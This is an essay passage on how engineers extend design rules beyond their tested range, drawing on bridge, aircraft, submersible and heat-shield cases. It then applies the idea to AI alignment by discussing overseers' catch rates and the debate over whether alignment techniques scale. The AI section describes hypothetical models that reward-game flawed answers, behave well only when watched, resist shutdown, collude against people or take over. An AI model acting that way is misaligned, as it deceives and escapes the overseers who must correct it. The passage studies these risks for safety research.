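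Other surveys give similar results. Duckenfield collected 32 Irish failures and found no new types among them. If these were a random sample, the 3/n formula would put the share of new types below about 9%, but he picked cases with good technical detail and interesting lessons. He also says Irish structures tend to be smaller and less innovative than those elsewhere, so few of them would have gone beyond established practice. In Germany, Bauherren-Schutzbund's *Starker Anstieg der Bauschäden* (2015) attributes 3% of building defects to unforeseeable influences, but most of the defects it covers are far less serious than a collapse.

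Unknown mechanisms could explain more of the collapses in Elskes's older list. He attributed 11 of the 42, or 26%, to insufficient strength with no other recognisable cause. Some of these bridges may have failed in ways their designers did not understand, and others because of miscalculation.

All these shares depend on how an analyst defines error. Terwel and colleagues measure a designer against what competent practitioners normally did at the time. By that standard, the failures of Tacoma Narrows and the original Comet cabin would probably count as force majeure because the designs followed accepted practice, though another analyst could reasonably call both design errors. Blockley's *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977) assessed 23 major accidents and found that human error "of one form or another" was the dominant reason, a description broad enough to include an engineer who extends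 a formula too far. Classifying failures by who made the mistake may therefore hide some that involved a rule used outside its tested range.

Counting cases also gives a small failure the same weight as a disaster. The Quebec collapse killed 75 people, while the 401 newspaper cases include 43 deaths over 17 years. Terwel and colleagues point out that no rare, very large catastrophe happened in the Netherlands during that period.

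### Why the share of failures is not a risk

Terwel and colleagues classed only about 15% of the newspaper cases as unusual designs. Petroski likewise told Grayson that collapses tend to happen to standard structures, because engineers take more care over daring ones. Neither observation shows that unusual designs are safer, since most structures are standard ones. The risk depends on how many unusual designs people built:

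| Unusual designs as a share of all structures | Failure rate of unusual designs, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 times as high |
| 15% | The same |
| 30% | 0.4 times as high |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Terwel and colleagues give the same warning about the factors they found behind failures, such as complexity, time pressure and poor communication, because they usually could not tell how often successful projects had those factors too.

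Surveys of failures also can't show how well warning signs predict failure. Brady describes Sibly and Walker's evidence that every one of their bridge types had shown signs of trouble before the disaster, including potentially destructive oscillations in the Thousand Islands Bridge before Tacoma Narrows fell. In the Dutch newspaper cases, at least 168 structures showed physical signs such as cracks or sagging before they failed completely. But cracks and movements are often normal, and a survey of failures leaves out the structures that cracked and stayed up.

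### Extrapolations that succeeded

Some very large extrapolations worked. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 has a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record, and originally had no stiffening truss. Stephenson's Britannia Bridge, which opened three years after his Dee bridge fell, had wrought-iron tubes almost five times as long as the Dee girders. The longest cable-stayed bridges have spans more than twice the maximum intended for that type of bridge.

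Comparing the bridges by span alone would give an engineer almost no idea of which ones were in danger:

| Bridge | Main span compared with earlier bridges of its type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 1878 | Within existing experience | Fell |
| Quebec, 1907 | About 5% above the record | Fell during construction |
| George Washington, 1931 | Nearly double the record | Stands |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 20% above the record | Stands |
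| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Two-thirds of the record | Fell |

In *Success Through Failure*, Petroski attributes the success of the George Washington Bridge largely to the mass of its cables and deck, which the wind could hardly move. In the invented flutter example, friction removed 5% of the swing in each cycle and the wind added 8%. If the deck were 5.5 times as heavy, as the George Washington's was compared with Tacoma's, and nothing else changed, the wind would add only about 1.5% and the swing would die away. The George Washington was also wider for its length, with a ratio of span to width less than half of Tacoma's.

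Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge, deliberately relied on its weight to steady it under traffic. It is less clear whether he also knew that the weight would prevent oscillation in the wind, and the evidence is indirect. *The Design Climate for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* places the George Washington in the same design climate as Tacoma Narrows. Ammann later worked on the much lighter Bronx-Whitestone, and the 1941 report he signed said that engineers had not expected wind to threaten such large bridges.

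He probably did not know, then, that mass protected the bridge from oscillation as well as from traffic. If so, the George Washington succeeded partly by luck as an extrapolation, and was a dangerous precedent for the much lighter deck at Tacoma. Petroski advises in *Design as Obviating Failure* that imitating a past success is safer when the copy is closer to the original.

The Britannia Bridge is a better example of deliberate care, because Stephenson was using a new form and relied on a proof test before leaving out the chains. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) argues that untried designs often succeed because engineers work cautiously from fundamentals and take little for granted. That would help explain why a huge step can be safer than a small extension of a familiar type. But a few well-known successes are a selective sample, just as a few well-known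 failures are.

### What a base rate would require

A base rate for this kind of failure would be the number of designs that failed because a rule did not hold outside its tested range, divided by the number that relied on a rule outside its range. The practice would be reckless if five of ten such designs failed this way, but fairly safe if five of 5,000 did.

Petroski names five suspension bridges that set span records between 1903 and 1937, from the Williamsburg to the Golden Gate, and none of them collapsed. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The list also omits Tacoma Narrows, which set no record for span. To include it, a historian would have to sort bridges by weight, width or stiffness, and people recognised the importance of those variables largely because Tacoma Narrows fell. A fair count would use variables chosen without knowledge of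 which bridges failed.

The historian would also have to decide whether to count only collapses or every structure whose strength the rule predicted wrongly. The Toronto tests showed that the 1963 shear rule overestimates the strength of deep concrete slabs, but most thick slabs designed under it are presumably still standing. A count of collapses would therefore miss many of the rule's wrong predictions. Any count would also need to follow structures for decades, since the overpass in Laval stood for 36 years before it collapsed.

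Nobody has kept the records needed to work out how often structures fail when their design goes beyond the tested range of the rules. Insurers, courts and newspapers take an interest when something breaks, but even then the Dutch databases cover only a small part of an estimated 20,000 building mistakes a year. When a structure stands, usually nobody checks which tests its design rules came from or whether the design went beyond them, and its own engineers may not have known.

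## How engineers extend a tested range

When Washington State planned another suspension bridge at Tacoma Narrows, it chose a site only 61 metres from the bridge that had opened in 1950. It also wanted to cover the gratings that let wind through the older bridge's roadway. Before construction, the engineers had to find out whether placing the bridges so close together or covering the gratings could make a deck unstable.

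### Section models in a wind tunnel

Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues describe the tests in *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later*. They first chose the wind speed that the finished bridges had to withstand without fluttering. It was about 52 metres per second (117 miles per hour), a speed they expected once in 10,000 years. Estimating that speed was itself a large extrapolation, because the longest local wind record covered 36 years. They therefore deliberately set the design speeds above what the records suggested.

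They then built a 1/50 scale model of a slice of each deck. In such a test, the model hangs on springs, and the dimensionless ratio U/(f × B), wind speed divided by the product of twisting frequency and deck width, has to match that of the real bridge. The older deck is 18.3 metres wide and twists at 0.33 cycles per second, so the ratio is about 8.7 at a wind speed of 52 metres per second. If the springs make the model twist ten times as fast, at 3.3 cycles per second, a tunnel wind of only 10.5 metres per second gives the same ratio. Larsen estimated that the 1940 deck became unstable at a ratio of 4.

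To measure the effect of the wind, engineers can twist the model, release it and time how quickly the motion dies away, first in still air and then in wind. The difference gives a, the wind's contribution in the earlier equation for a twisting deck. They usually express it as a flutter derivative, A, a plain number that depends on the deck's shape and on U/(f × B). In one common convention,

a = (ρ × B⁴ × ω / I) × A

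where ρ is the density of the air, ω is 2π times the twisting frequency and I measures how hard each metre of deck is to turn. Flutter begins when a exceeds the structure's own damping, so engineers can measure A on a small model and calculate the flutter speed of the full-size bridge.

The older deck, tested alone, showed no flutter in winds of up to 63 metres per second. Covering the gratings lowered its flutter speed. Whether the deck remained safe depended on the real bridge's twisting frequency, which heavy traffic obscured in ordinary vibration records. The team closed the bridge one night, swung a 1.3-tonne weight from a forklift until the deck responded, and measured a twisting frequency of 0.33 cycles per second.

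In these tests only one slice could move at a time, and a slice cannot fully reproduce gusts, so the team built complete models of both bridges at 1/211 scale and tested them side by side. None of these models matches the Reynolds number of the full-size bridges. The mismatch usually matters little for a truss, because air separates from its sharp edges at any speed, but it can matter for a rounded deck. The method works only if engineers already know that flutter is the danger and which dimensionless groups control it.

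### Raising an aircraft's speed in steps

Engineers test a new aircraft for wing flutter by raising its speed in steps rather than going straight to its top speed. They first calculate the damping, or how fast vibration should die away, at each speed. The pilot starts well below the speed at which they predict flutter. At each step the crew shakes the aircraft and engineers measure the damping. They allow a higher speed only if the measurement agrees with the prediction.

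Suppose a vibration's damping is 5% at 300 knots, 4% at 320 and 3% at 340. A straight line through these figures reaches zero at 400 knots, so 360 looks safe. But in some aircraft the damping might stay near 5% until 350 knots and fall to zero by 355. A pilot increasing speed in steps of 20 knots would then pass the danger point with no warning.

The calculation matters because it can reveal a sudden drop in damping that the measurements so far do not show. Engineers also watch the frequencies of the wing's bending and twisting vibrations, which often move closer together before flutter begins. If damping or frequency departs from the prediction, the sensible response is to stop and find out why, even if the aircraft is still flying well.

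### Designing for cracks

De Havilland gave the Comet a "safe life" of 10,000 flights, after which it expected to repair or replace critical parts. Boeing designed the 707 to be fail-safe. The FAA describes a fail-safe structure as one with other paths for the load if a part breaks and features that stop or turn a crack, which often make it heavier and more complex. Modern damage-tolerant design combines the two approaches. Engineers assume that the structure has certain kinds of damage and show that the aircraft can still fly safely until the next inspection finds the damage.

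To set the inspections, they need to know the smallest crack that inspectors can reliably find, the crack length at which the structure fails, and how many flights it takes to grow from one to the other. Withey's crack-growth formula for the Comet lost near Elba gives a rough illustration. Inspecting at a third of the remaining life allows about three chances to find the crack:

| Smallest crack inspectors can find (mm) | Flights left before failure | Flights between inspections |
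|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,270 | 420 |
| 3 | 450 | 150 |
| 6 | 160 | 50 |
| 12 | 55 | 18 |

Halving the smallest crack size that inspectors can find almost triples the time available. Cutting the stress by a fifth would also roughly triple it, because the formula raises stress to the fifth power. Neither helps if inspectors can't reach the crack, as in the Comet.

The growth rate must come from tests on something that behaves like the product. For an aircraft, that means loading a new airframe as flights would, unlike the Comet's test section, which had been overloaded. Even a specimen tested this way may be unusually durable. Given the ninefold scatter in lifetimes described at the Comet inquiry, if one cabin survived 10,000 cycles, another of the same design could fail at about 1,100. Inspections protect against this scatter, which a single test cannot do.

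### Four preconditions

These methods depend on four conditions. Engineers have to know the regime variable, so that they vary and measure the right thing. They have to change it in small steps. A warning has to appear early enough before failure for someone to act on it. And the test article has to behave like the product.

Whether engineers need to take small steps depends on how much harm a failure would do. A wind-tunnel team can go straight to hurricane-force winds because a wrecked model hurts nobody, whereas a test pilot has to approach the limit slowly. The right step size also depends on how gradually the warning signs appear. An increase of 20 knots is cautious if damping fades over 100 knots, but reckless if it disappears within five. Engineers can't judge this from the steps already completed, so they need some explanation of how the failure develops.

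### The *Titan* submersible

OceanGate, an American company, built *Titan* to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,840 metres down. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, whereas deep-diving submersibles usually have hulls of steel or titanium. *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board.

The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) contains the record of calculations and tests:

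| Specimen | Implosion depth calculated for the design (m) | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| One-third model, 2016 | 13,200 | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| One-third model, July 2020 | 7,500 | Imploded at 2,800 m |
| One-third model, August 2020 | 7,500 | Stopped at 2,500 m, close to failure |
| Full-size hull, 2021 | 7,500 | Survived 4,200 m in a pressure tank |

OceanGate blamed the 2020 failures on wrinkles in the carbon fibre. It then made the final cylinder from five layers, curing each one before bonding the next on top. But it never built a model this way, so the hull that carried passengers was the only one made by the new process. The tank test subjected that hull to the pressure at a depth only 9% greater than the wreck's. Like the Comet's strength test, it did not show how many times the structure could be loaded safely.

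*Titan* then reached the wreck 13 times. If the dives had been independent, with a constant risk, 13 successes would still have been compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. They were probably not independent, because a dive can damage the hull. The hull finally failed at about 3,350 metres, shallower than it had been 13 times before, so depth alone was not the variable that OceanGate had overlooked.

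On the eleventh of these dives, in July 2022, people inside *Titan* and on a boat nearby heard a loud bang as it came up. The chief executive looked at the sensor data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." *Titan* reached the wreck twice more that month. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated at the time of the bang, so the later dives showed only that the damage was not yet fatal.

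OceanGate relied on acoustic sensors because it considered other inspections impractical. A coating and an outer shell covered the cylinder, which was also too thick for ultrasound to work well. The sensors counted the sounds of tiny cracks. A count of 30 in one dive triggered a yellow warning, and 50 triggered a red one, at which point the pilot was supposed to abort. The company had some reason to trust monitoring, because it had used sensor data to decide when to stop the test in August 2020. But it had based the warning levels on an earlier, cracked hull and on the 2020 models, all made differently from the final hull.

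The sensors never triggered a warning after the bang. According to testimony reported by GeekWire, acoustic activity rose on the next dive and then fell on the two after that. Someone who took quiet as a sign of health would have found the drop reassuring.

The strain gauges, which measured how much the hull deformed, were more informative. OceanGate plotted their readings against time, which made it hard to compare dives. The NTSB plotted them against depth and found that after the bang, the hull at some gauges no longer deformed in proportion to pressure near the surface, though it still did deeper down. Separated layers would behave this way, moving differently until the water pressed them together. So the data contained a clear sign of damage eleven months before the implosion. OceanGate could not have used them to predict how many dives remained, because the pattern barely changed over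 the next three.

The NTSB thinks *Titan* then suffered further damage of unknown origin, perhaps from spending part of a winter outdoors or from being towed about 2,900 nautical miles. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* gives more weight to damage that built up with each dive. OceanGate had not tested the hull for either.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists "excessive reliance" on the monitoring system among the main causes, along with the failure to analyse how many dives the hull could survive. *Titan* sent a routine message about dropping weights seven seconds before it imploded. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada points out that nobody had shown that the acoustic system would consistently give enough warning to reach the surface.

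### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule has a heat shield made of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away gradually during re-entry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, pieces of the char broke off instead. NASA took about 200 samples from the shield and compared them with readings from sensors inside it.

National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains the cause NASA announced in December 2024. Gas formed inside the Avcoat, could not escape because the material was not porous enough, and cracked the char. The more porous parts of the same shield had not lost material this way, which is good evidence for the explanation. Orion's route also contributed. The capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose and dipped again, and between the dips gas kept forming inside the Avcoat even though the surface heating had eased.

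Before the flight, NASA had tested Avcoat at higher heating rates than Orion encountered. At those rates, Avcoat forms a porous char that lets gas escape, so the tests did not reveal the problem that appeared under the flight's milder heating.

In May 2024, NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* reported that engineers were considering changing either the Artemis II heat shield or the re-entry. NASA kept the shield design and changed the re-entry. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* says NASA cut the target distance from 2,300 to about 1,700 nautical miles to shorten the time involved.

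Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, was among the critics who thought this was too risky with a crew. They argued mainly that NASA could not yet predict how cracks in the char would start and spread, so it could not be sure they would stay small. Laboratory tests on blocks of Avcoat could support the explanation, but a whole shield might behave differently. Artemis I had also revealed unexpected melting in the bolts between Orion's two modules, a separate problem that ground tests had missed. NASA modified the bolts too, so both remedies would first fly with people on board. Another flight without a crew would have tested them but caused a long delay.

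| Precondition | *Titan* | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Known regime variable | Number of dives, storage and towing not studied | Heating pattern during re-entry, identified after Artemis I |
| Small steps | One dive at a time, with no idea how many were safe | One change of route, with a crew on its first flight |
| Warning before failure | Alarm levels taken from different hulls | Damage on Artemis I, but no way to stop a re-entry once begun |
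| Representative test article | None apart from the hull in service | Blocks of Avcoat and the whole Artemis I shield |

NASA's decision had much better support than OceanGate's. NASA had found a mechanism, checked it against tests and changed the condition that seemed to cause the damage. The critics' strongest objections were to the missing steps and the lack of any escape. *It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right* (Gioino, 2026) takes its title from the flight director's description of the return.

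Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. The safe landing alone is very weak evidence that the decision was right, because a flight with a one in ten chance of killing the crew would also end well nine times out of ten. The condition of the shield is better evidence. After its first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that the shield lost much less char than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and that the loss was consistent with the later ground tests. If the explanation for the Artemis I char loss had been wrong, the result could easily have been different. But NASA gave no measurements then, and it still had to X-ray the shield and cut samples from it, which could reveal cracks in char that had stayed in place.

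## AI alignment and the model's capability relative to its overseers

NASA identified the heating pattern that had damaged Orion's heat shield and changed it before flying a crew. AI developers also have a suspected regime variable, relative capability, but they can measure it only roughly. Relative capability is how capable a model is at a task compared with the overseer who judges its work, including any tools the overseer uses. An alignment technique may work well while overseers can find most of a model's serious errors, then fail once they no longer can, with no sign of trouble in earlier tests.

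### Relative capability and the catch rate

A model's capability relative to its overseers is different from its capability alone. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself to play Go far better than any person, yet people could judge its results perfectly because the rules determine who wins. A much weaker program that translates contracts into Korean can mislead a manager who doesn't read Korean.

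A model's capability relative to the same overseer also varies between tasks. A programmer might find nearly every mistake in a ten-line function, half the mistakes in a large program, and very few in a plan whose results will take years to appear. Tools can help the overseer. A mathematician who cannot follow a long proof can run it through a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, if the proof is written in a formal language. She still has to make sure that the formal theorem is the one she wanted to prove.

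Relative capability is like the dimensionless groups that Froude used for ships, because it can stay the same while both the model and the overseer improve. Tests of weak models with weak overseers would be good evidence about strong models with strong overseers if relative capability were the only thing that mattered, but nobody has established that it is.

Capability has no agreed unit, so a catch rate is easier to work with. This is the share of a model's serious errors that the overseer notices on a given kind of task. It should fall as the model becomes more capable relative to the overseer.

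### How three techniques depend on the overseer

When a model is trained on human ratings, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first to score higher. If raters prefer a wrong answer because it looks right, the training rewards it. Using more raters helps only if their errors are random. If each rater errs on a random 10% of answers, the majority of a large group is nearly always right. But if a confident tone fools 60% of raters, the majority is wrong no matter how many raters there are.

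Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that raters' errors are systematic, so a model that learns to predict ratings perfectly will learn the errors too. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of the essay, accepts this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He adds that removing every error from the training data might not be enough, because a capable model can already predict fairly well how people judge things, and training may lead it to use that ability. On questions the training never covered, the model would then give the answers people would approve of, including the wrong ones.

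In training on written principles, developers write down how the model should behave, and an AI judge, often a version of the same model, checks the model's answers against those principles. People no longer have to judge each answer, but someone still has to notice when the judge applies a principle badly, for example when it fails to enforce a rule against false claims because it cannot recognise that a claim is false.

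Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. This can reveal a bad plan that isn't visible in the answer. It works only if the overseer recognises a bad step and the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Yudkowsky warns against training a model to avoid whatever such a review detects, because this will partly improve the reasoning and partly make bad reasoning harder to detect.

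### A toy model

None of these techniques needs a perfect overseer, and a simple model with invented figures shows why. Suppose a model can either admit that it cannot do a task, which scores 0, or give a convincing but flawed answer. The flawed answer scores 1 if the overseer misses the flaw and loses 4 if the overseer catches it. With c for the catch rate,

expected score of a flawed answer = (1 − c) × 1 − c × 4 = 1 − 5c

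| Catch rate | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 90% | −3.5 |
| 50% | −1.5 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 10% | +0.5 |

Training still discourages flawed answers when overseers catch only half of them, but the same scoring rule encourages them when the catch rate is below 20%. The model doesn't have to calculate this, because training makes whatever has scored well more common.

A developer who tries the technique at catch rates of 90, 70, 50 and 30% will see it remove flawed answers every time. The model's result changes only beyond the tested range, as with the invented blocks that all crushed at a stress of 100.

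The expected score rises steadily as the catch rate falls, so someone who plotted it could see that it would reach zero at 20%. But developers mostly observe behaviour, and if training works well, flawed answers stay rare up to the threshold. Developers also can't calculate the catch rate from their records, which leave out the errors nobody noticed. They can estimate it by planting errors. If overseers find all of 50 planted errors, the 3/n rule puts the miss rate below about 6%, but only for the kinds of errors people know how to plant.

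Harsher penalties move the threshold, much as a larger safety factor would. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of p, the threshold is 1/(1 + p), so a penalty of 9 lowers it to 10% and a penalty of 99 lowers it to 1%. But harsher penalties also apply to good work that overseers wrongly reject. If overseers reject 5% of correct answers, a correct answer has an expected score of 0.75 under the original penalty and −4 under a penalty of 99, and training with the larger penalty would teach the model to attempt nothing.

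The toy model describes an incentive, and an AI model may not act on it. A model trained to be honest at a catch rate of 90% might stay honest at 10%, if honesty has become a general habit and nobody trains it further on work they cannot check. The change in incentive at 20% matters if training continues below that rate, or if the model's behaviour already depends on its chance of being caught. Much of the dispute about alignment is over how likely those conditions are.

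### The case that alignment techniques will fail

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train a model by letting it do something catastrophic and then marking the result as bad. They have to train and test it while its mistakes are survivable, then rely on the results once it is capable enough for a mistake to be catastrophic. He thinks very little will carry over, because a more intelligent system faces choices that a weaker one never did, such as whether to escape its developers' control.

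Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only at the higher level of capability. The most troublesome is deception, in which a model behaves well because it is being watched. Once a model can do this competently, overseers can no longer use its behaviour to look for other problems. He reasons that if deception appears at a typical point among these problems, about half of the others will appear after it.

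He also doubts that people could check the work that matters most. He argues that if they can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. A plan that achieves something people could not have worked out will use facts they do not know. *The Problem*, another statement of the pessimistic case, predicts that systems with human-level generality will quickly lead to AI that surpasses people in all capacities. If so, the catch rate would eventually fall on every task without an easy check.

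Yudkowsky thinks that researchers would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they have solved other scientific problems, but that they will not get the retries.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, describes a different mechanism, the "sharp left turn", in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside its training conditions, but its good behaviour will not. In his example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains a system to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly, and its staff conclude that alignment was easy. The system then becomes much more capable and starts to resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with whatever it is pursuing.

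Soares thinks abilities carry over better than goals because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so training corrects it. But many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, just as several curves fitted the data from all 23 shuttle flights but gave different predictions for 31°F. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and this gave humans appetites for food and sex. When people became clever enough to understand this, they invented contraception rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

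This failure could happen even if overseers had judged every training example correctly, so it depends on how general a model's abilities are as well as on relative capability. It is also hard to test. Soares expects models to improve on most measures of alignment before the turn and says that such results should not reassure anyone. He acknowledges that sceptics are therefore likely to remain unconvinced until it is too late. He may still be right, but this leaves his prediction resting heavily on a single case, in which nobody was supervising the process.

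### The case that developers can extend them

Christiano agrees that there is a first occasion on which a failure would be fatal, and that no existing plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. But he disagrees that so little will carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. Developers can keep training as capability rises, in steps small enough for each to be informative about the next, rather than training a weak model and then suddenly relying on a very strong one. He thinks they can also study deception in advance, using models that are not yet good at it. A developer who solves deception can then look for any other problems it was hiding.

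He also proposes making the overseer more capable, and is most hopeful about methods in which the system that assigns the rewards becomes more intelligent alongside the model being trained. For instance, developers could train AI systems to find convincing objections to each other's proposals. In the toy model, this corresponds to improving the overseer as fast as the AI model improves, which keeps the catch rate above 20%.

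Christiano proposes animal breeding as an alternative to Soares's analogy with evolution, because developers, like breeders, can select deliberately for what they want. He thinks that if people had been bred for friendliness and obedience, they would probably be friendly and obedient. He also thinks that if the cleverest of the friendly people ran the breeding in each generation, it might keep working far beyond present human abilities before it broke down.

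Christiano's case depends heavily on the claim that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. This is true of some tasks. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. Checking a design for an unknown danger is harder, because the reviewer has to think of the danger first. The engineers who reviewed the Tacoma Narrows design had time to look for its flaw, but they relied on the same theory as its designer and missed it. Christiano's claim may hold for most research but fail on the few questions where an error would do the most harm.

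Under Jan Leike's plan, people would only need to check models about as capable as themselves. He described it in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, when he and Ilya Sutskever led a team at OpenAI. They proposed to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human level and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but others have kept the idea. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* assigns a central role to automated alignment research.

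The plan would avoid a single long extrapolation by people. But somebody has to judge whether the automated researcher's results are correct, and the toy model rewards convincing but flawed results when checking is poor. The plan is most plausible if people can test the early results by experiment.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith tries to clarify what a "first critical try" means. He points out that people sometimes get complex projects right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising under conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough to be informative. So the need to succeed at the first attempt does not by itself justify pessimism about alignment. The pessimist also has to show that no safe test of an AI would be similar enough to be informative.

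Carlsmith adds that developers might be able to avoid some of these dangerous moments. He distinguishes a world in which one AI could take over alone from one in which several could do it by cooperating, or by seeking power at around the same time without any agreement. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over alone, and that this may be possible. Preventing the other cases is harder, since the obvious way to restrain one very capable AI is to use others.

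### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online material, considers a way to narrow the gap between test and use. Developers could make a weak AI believe it had a chance to seize power, and train it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the result would apply to a far more capable AI only if the developers' theory of how it thinks were right, and nobody could have tested that theory on an AI that capable.

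A participant in the online discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* pointed out that progress in small steps does not remove this difficulty, because developers still reach a point after which they cannot learn from a failure. But small steps do reduce how much can change between the last safe test and the first dangerous use, which was Christiano's argument for them.

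Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in late 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that most large language models seemed pretty well aligned. He expected developers to cope if they only had to train away bad behaviour that was easy to detect, but he thought the hard part was still to come.

A commenter on Hubinger's essay objected that developers already had evidence about the hard part. Older theories had predicted that capable AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly, the commenter argued, but the systems companies built behaved more like people. This is a fair point against anyone who expected ruthlessness at today's level of capability. It is weaker against Yudkowsky or Soares, who expect it later, although their view gains no support from predictions that can't be tested yet.

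A similar exchange followed *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the argument over Soares's prediction. One commenter was optimistic because capabilities had grown fairly smoothly, and smooth growth lets developers learn from each generation of models and correct the next. Someone else paraphrased this, admitting the paraphrase was uncharitable, as a claim that a sharp left turn will never happen because it has not happened yet. Bridge designers reasoned this way before 1940, but the optimist had a better argument than they did because he gave a reason to expect steady progress and named what would undermine it, such as AI systems improving themselves without human involvement.

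The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who imagine an AI acting on its own tend to expect its good behaviour to break down, while those who imagine continued supervision tend to expect it to last. The review's author ends up mostly pessimistic.

In May 2026, Yudkowsky complained in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that critics had misread him. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He had meant that researchers will not learn enough from weaker AIs, not that they will learn nothing. He compared the problem to the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, after 11 months in space and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that small amounts of fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine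 restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown other probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

Several replies to the 2026 essay argued that the remaining disagreement is about how much knowledge will carry over from safe tests. Both sides accept that some will, and that a large enough failure would be final. The historical examples show that too little may carry over, but they don't show how much will with AI. This criticism seems right, because the Mars Observer failure and the successful Moon landing were both hand-picked, and nobody has the base rate that would show which is more typical.

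Being optimistic about alignment also does not mean being confident in the outcome. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike's warning that a problem can be solvable without having been solved. It also reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. By the standards of civil engineering, that is an enormous risk to accept after a serious effort.

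### A test subject that can react

Unlike a bridge, a model might behave differently when engineers are watching it, if it can tell a test from real use and its training has made its behaviour depend on the difference. Yudkowsky compares testing such a model to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a sensible thief would repay the ten.

Repaying small loans may be only weak evidence that a borrower can be trusted with a large one. Suppose a borrower is equally likely to be an honest person, who always repays, or a thief, who keeps a ten-dollar loan 1% of the time. After the borrower repays 100 such loans, the chance that they are a thief falls from 50% to about 27%. But if thieves repay every small loan and keep only a large one, the chance stays at 50% however many small loans are repaid.

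Engineering tests can also alter what they test, as de Havilland's overloads did to the Comet's test cabin, but engineers can avoid this by using a fresh specimen. A fresh copy of a model may not help AI developers, because it has the original's ability to recognise a test.

The comparison with bridges is weakest on testing, because a model, unlike a bridge, might recognise a test and behave differently during it. This puts AI developers in a worse position than bridge engineers. How much worse depends on whether models can do this reliably, which experiments would have to establish. Developers can make tests more realistic, or examine a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour.

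### Cheap copies

Developers can run copies of a model in thousands of situations for little money, whereas the Toronto engineers needed three truckloads of concrete for one slab. Developers can also repeat a test with a single change, which an accident investigator can almost never do. Copies of a model are identical, unlike the Comet's cabins, so their results vary only with the situation and any randomness in how the model picks its words.

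Developers can copy a model and run thousands of trials in an afternoon, which makes it practical to show that a failure is rare. But a developer who can check 3,000 answers because they are easy to check learns little about the model's answers that are hard to check.

Identical copies of a model also share all its faults, so a model that fails in a new situation is likely to fail the same way wherever it is in use. Bolts in a weak batch usually vary in strength, so a structure built with them may still hold. Shared faults make Carlsmith's scenario, in which many AIs seek power at around the same time without having agreed to, more plausible than it would be if the systems differed from one another.

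### Improving the overseer

Engineers improve their inspections as well as their structures. AI developers may be able to improve their checks much faster, because the technology that makes a model more capable also produces better tools for checking it. Bridge builders never had this advantage, and it is the best reason to think that a model's capability relative to its overseers could stay within the tested range as the model becomes more capable.

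Assistance helps more when the assistants make different mistakes. In the toy model, suppose five AI reviewers each catch only 5% of flawed answers. If they miss flaws independently of one another, together they catch about 23%, just enough to keep flawed answers unprofitable. If all five miss the same flaws, together they still catch only 5%, and a flawed answer has an expected score of +0.75. Five copies of one model would be close to the second case.

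Using AI to oversee AI also changes what developers have to trust. Carlsmith notes that people who cannot follow what a very capable system is doing may need another very capable system to supervise it, and that the two together might be able to do what neither could do alone. He suggests limiting their chances to communicate, and using narrower tools and other software whose properties people can verify. *AGI Ruin* is more pessimistic and expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate with each other against people. Christiano answers that developers can train a reviewer to win by exposing the other system's mistakes, so that the reviewer's usefulness does not depend on its good will. This works only if someone can judge whether an objection is sound, which is easier than finding the objection but can still be difficult.

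### Learning from failures

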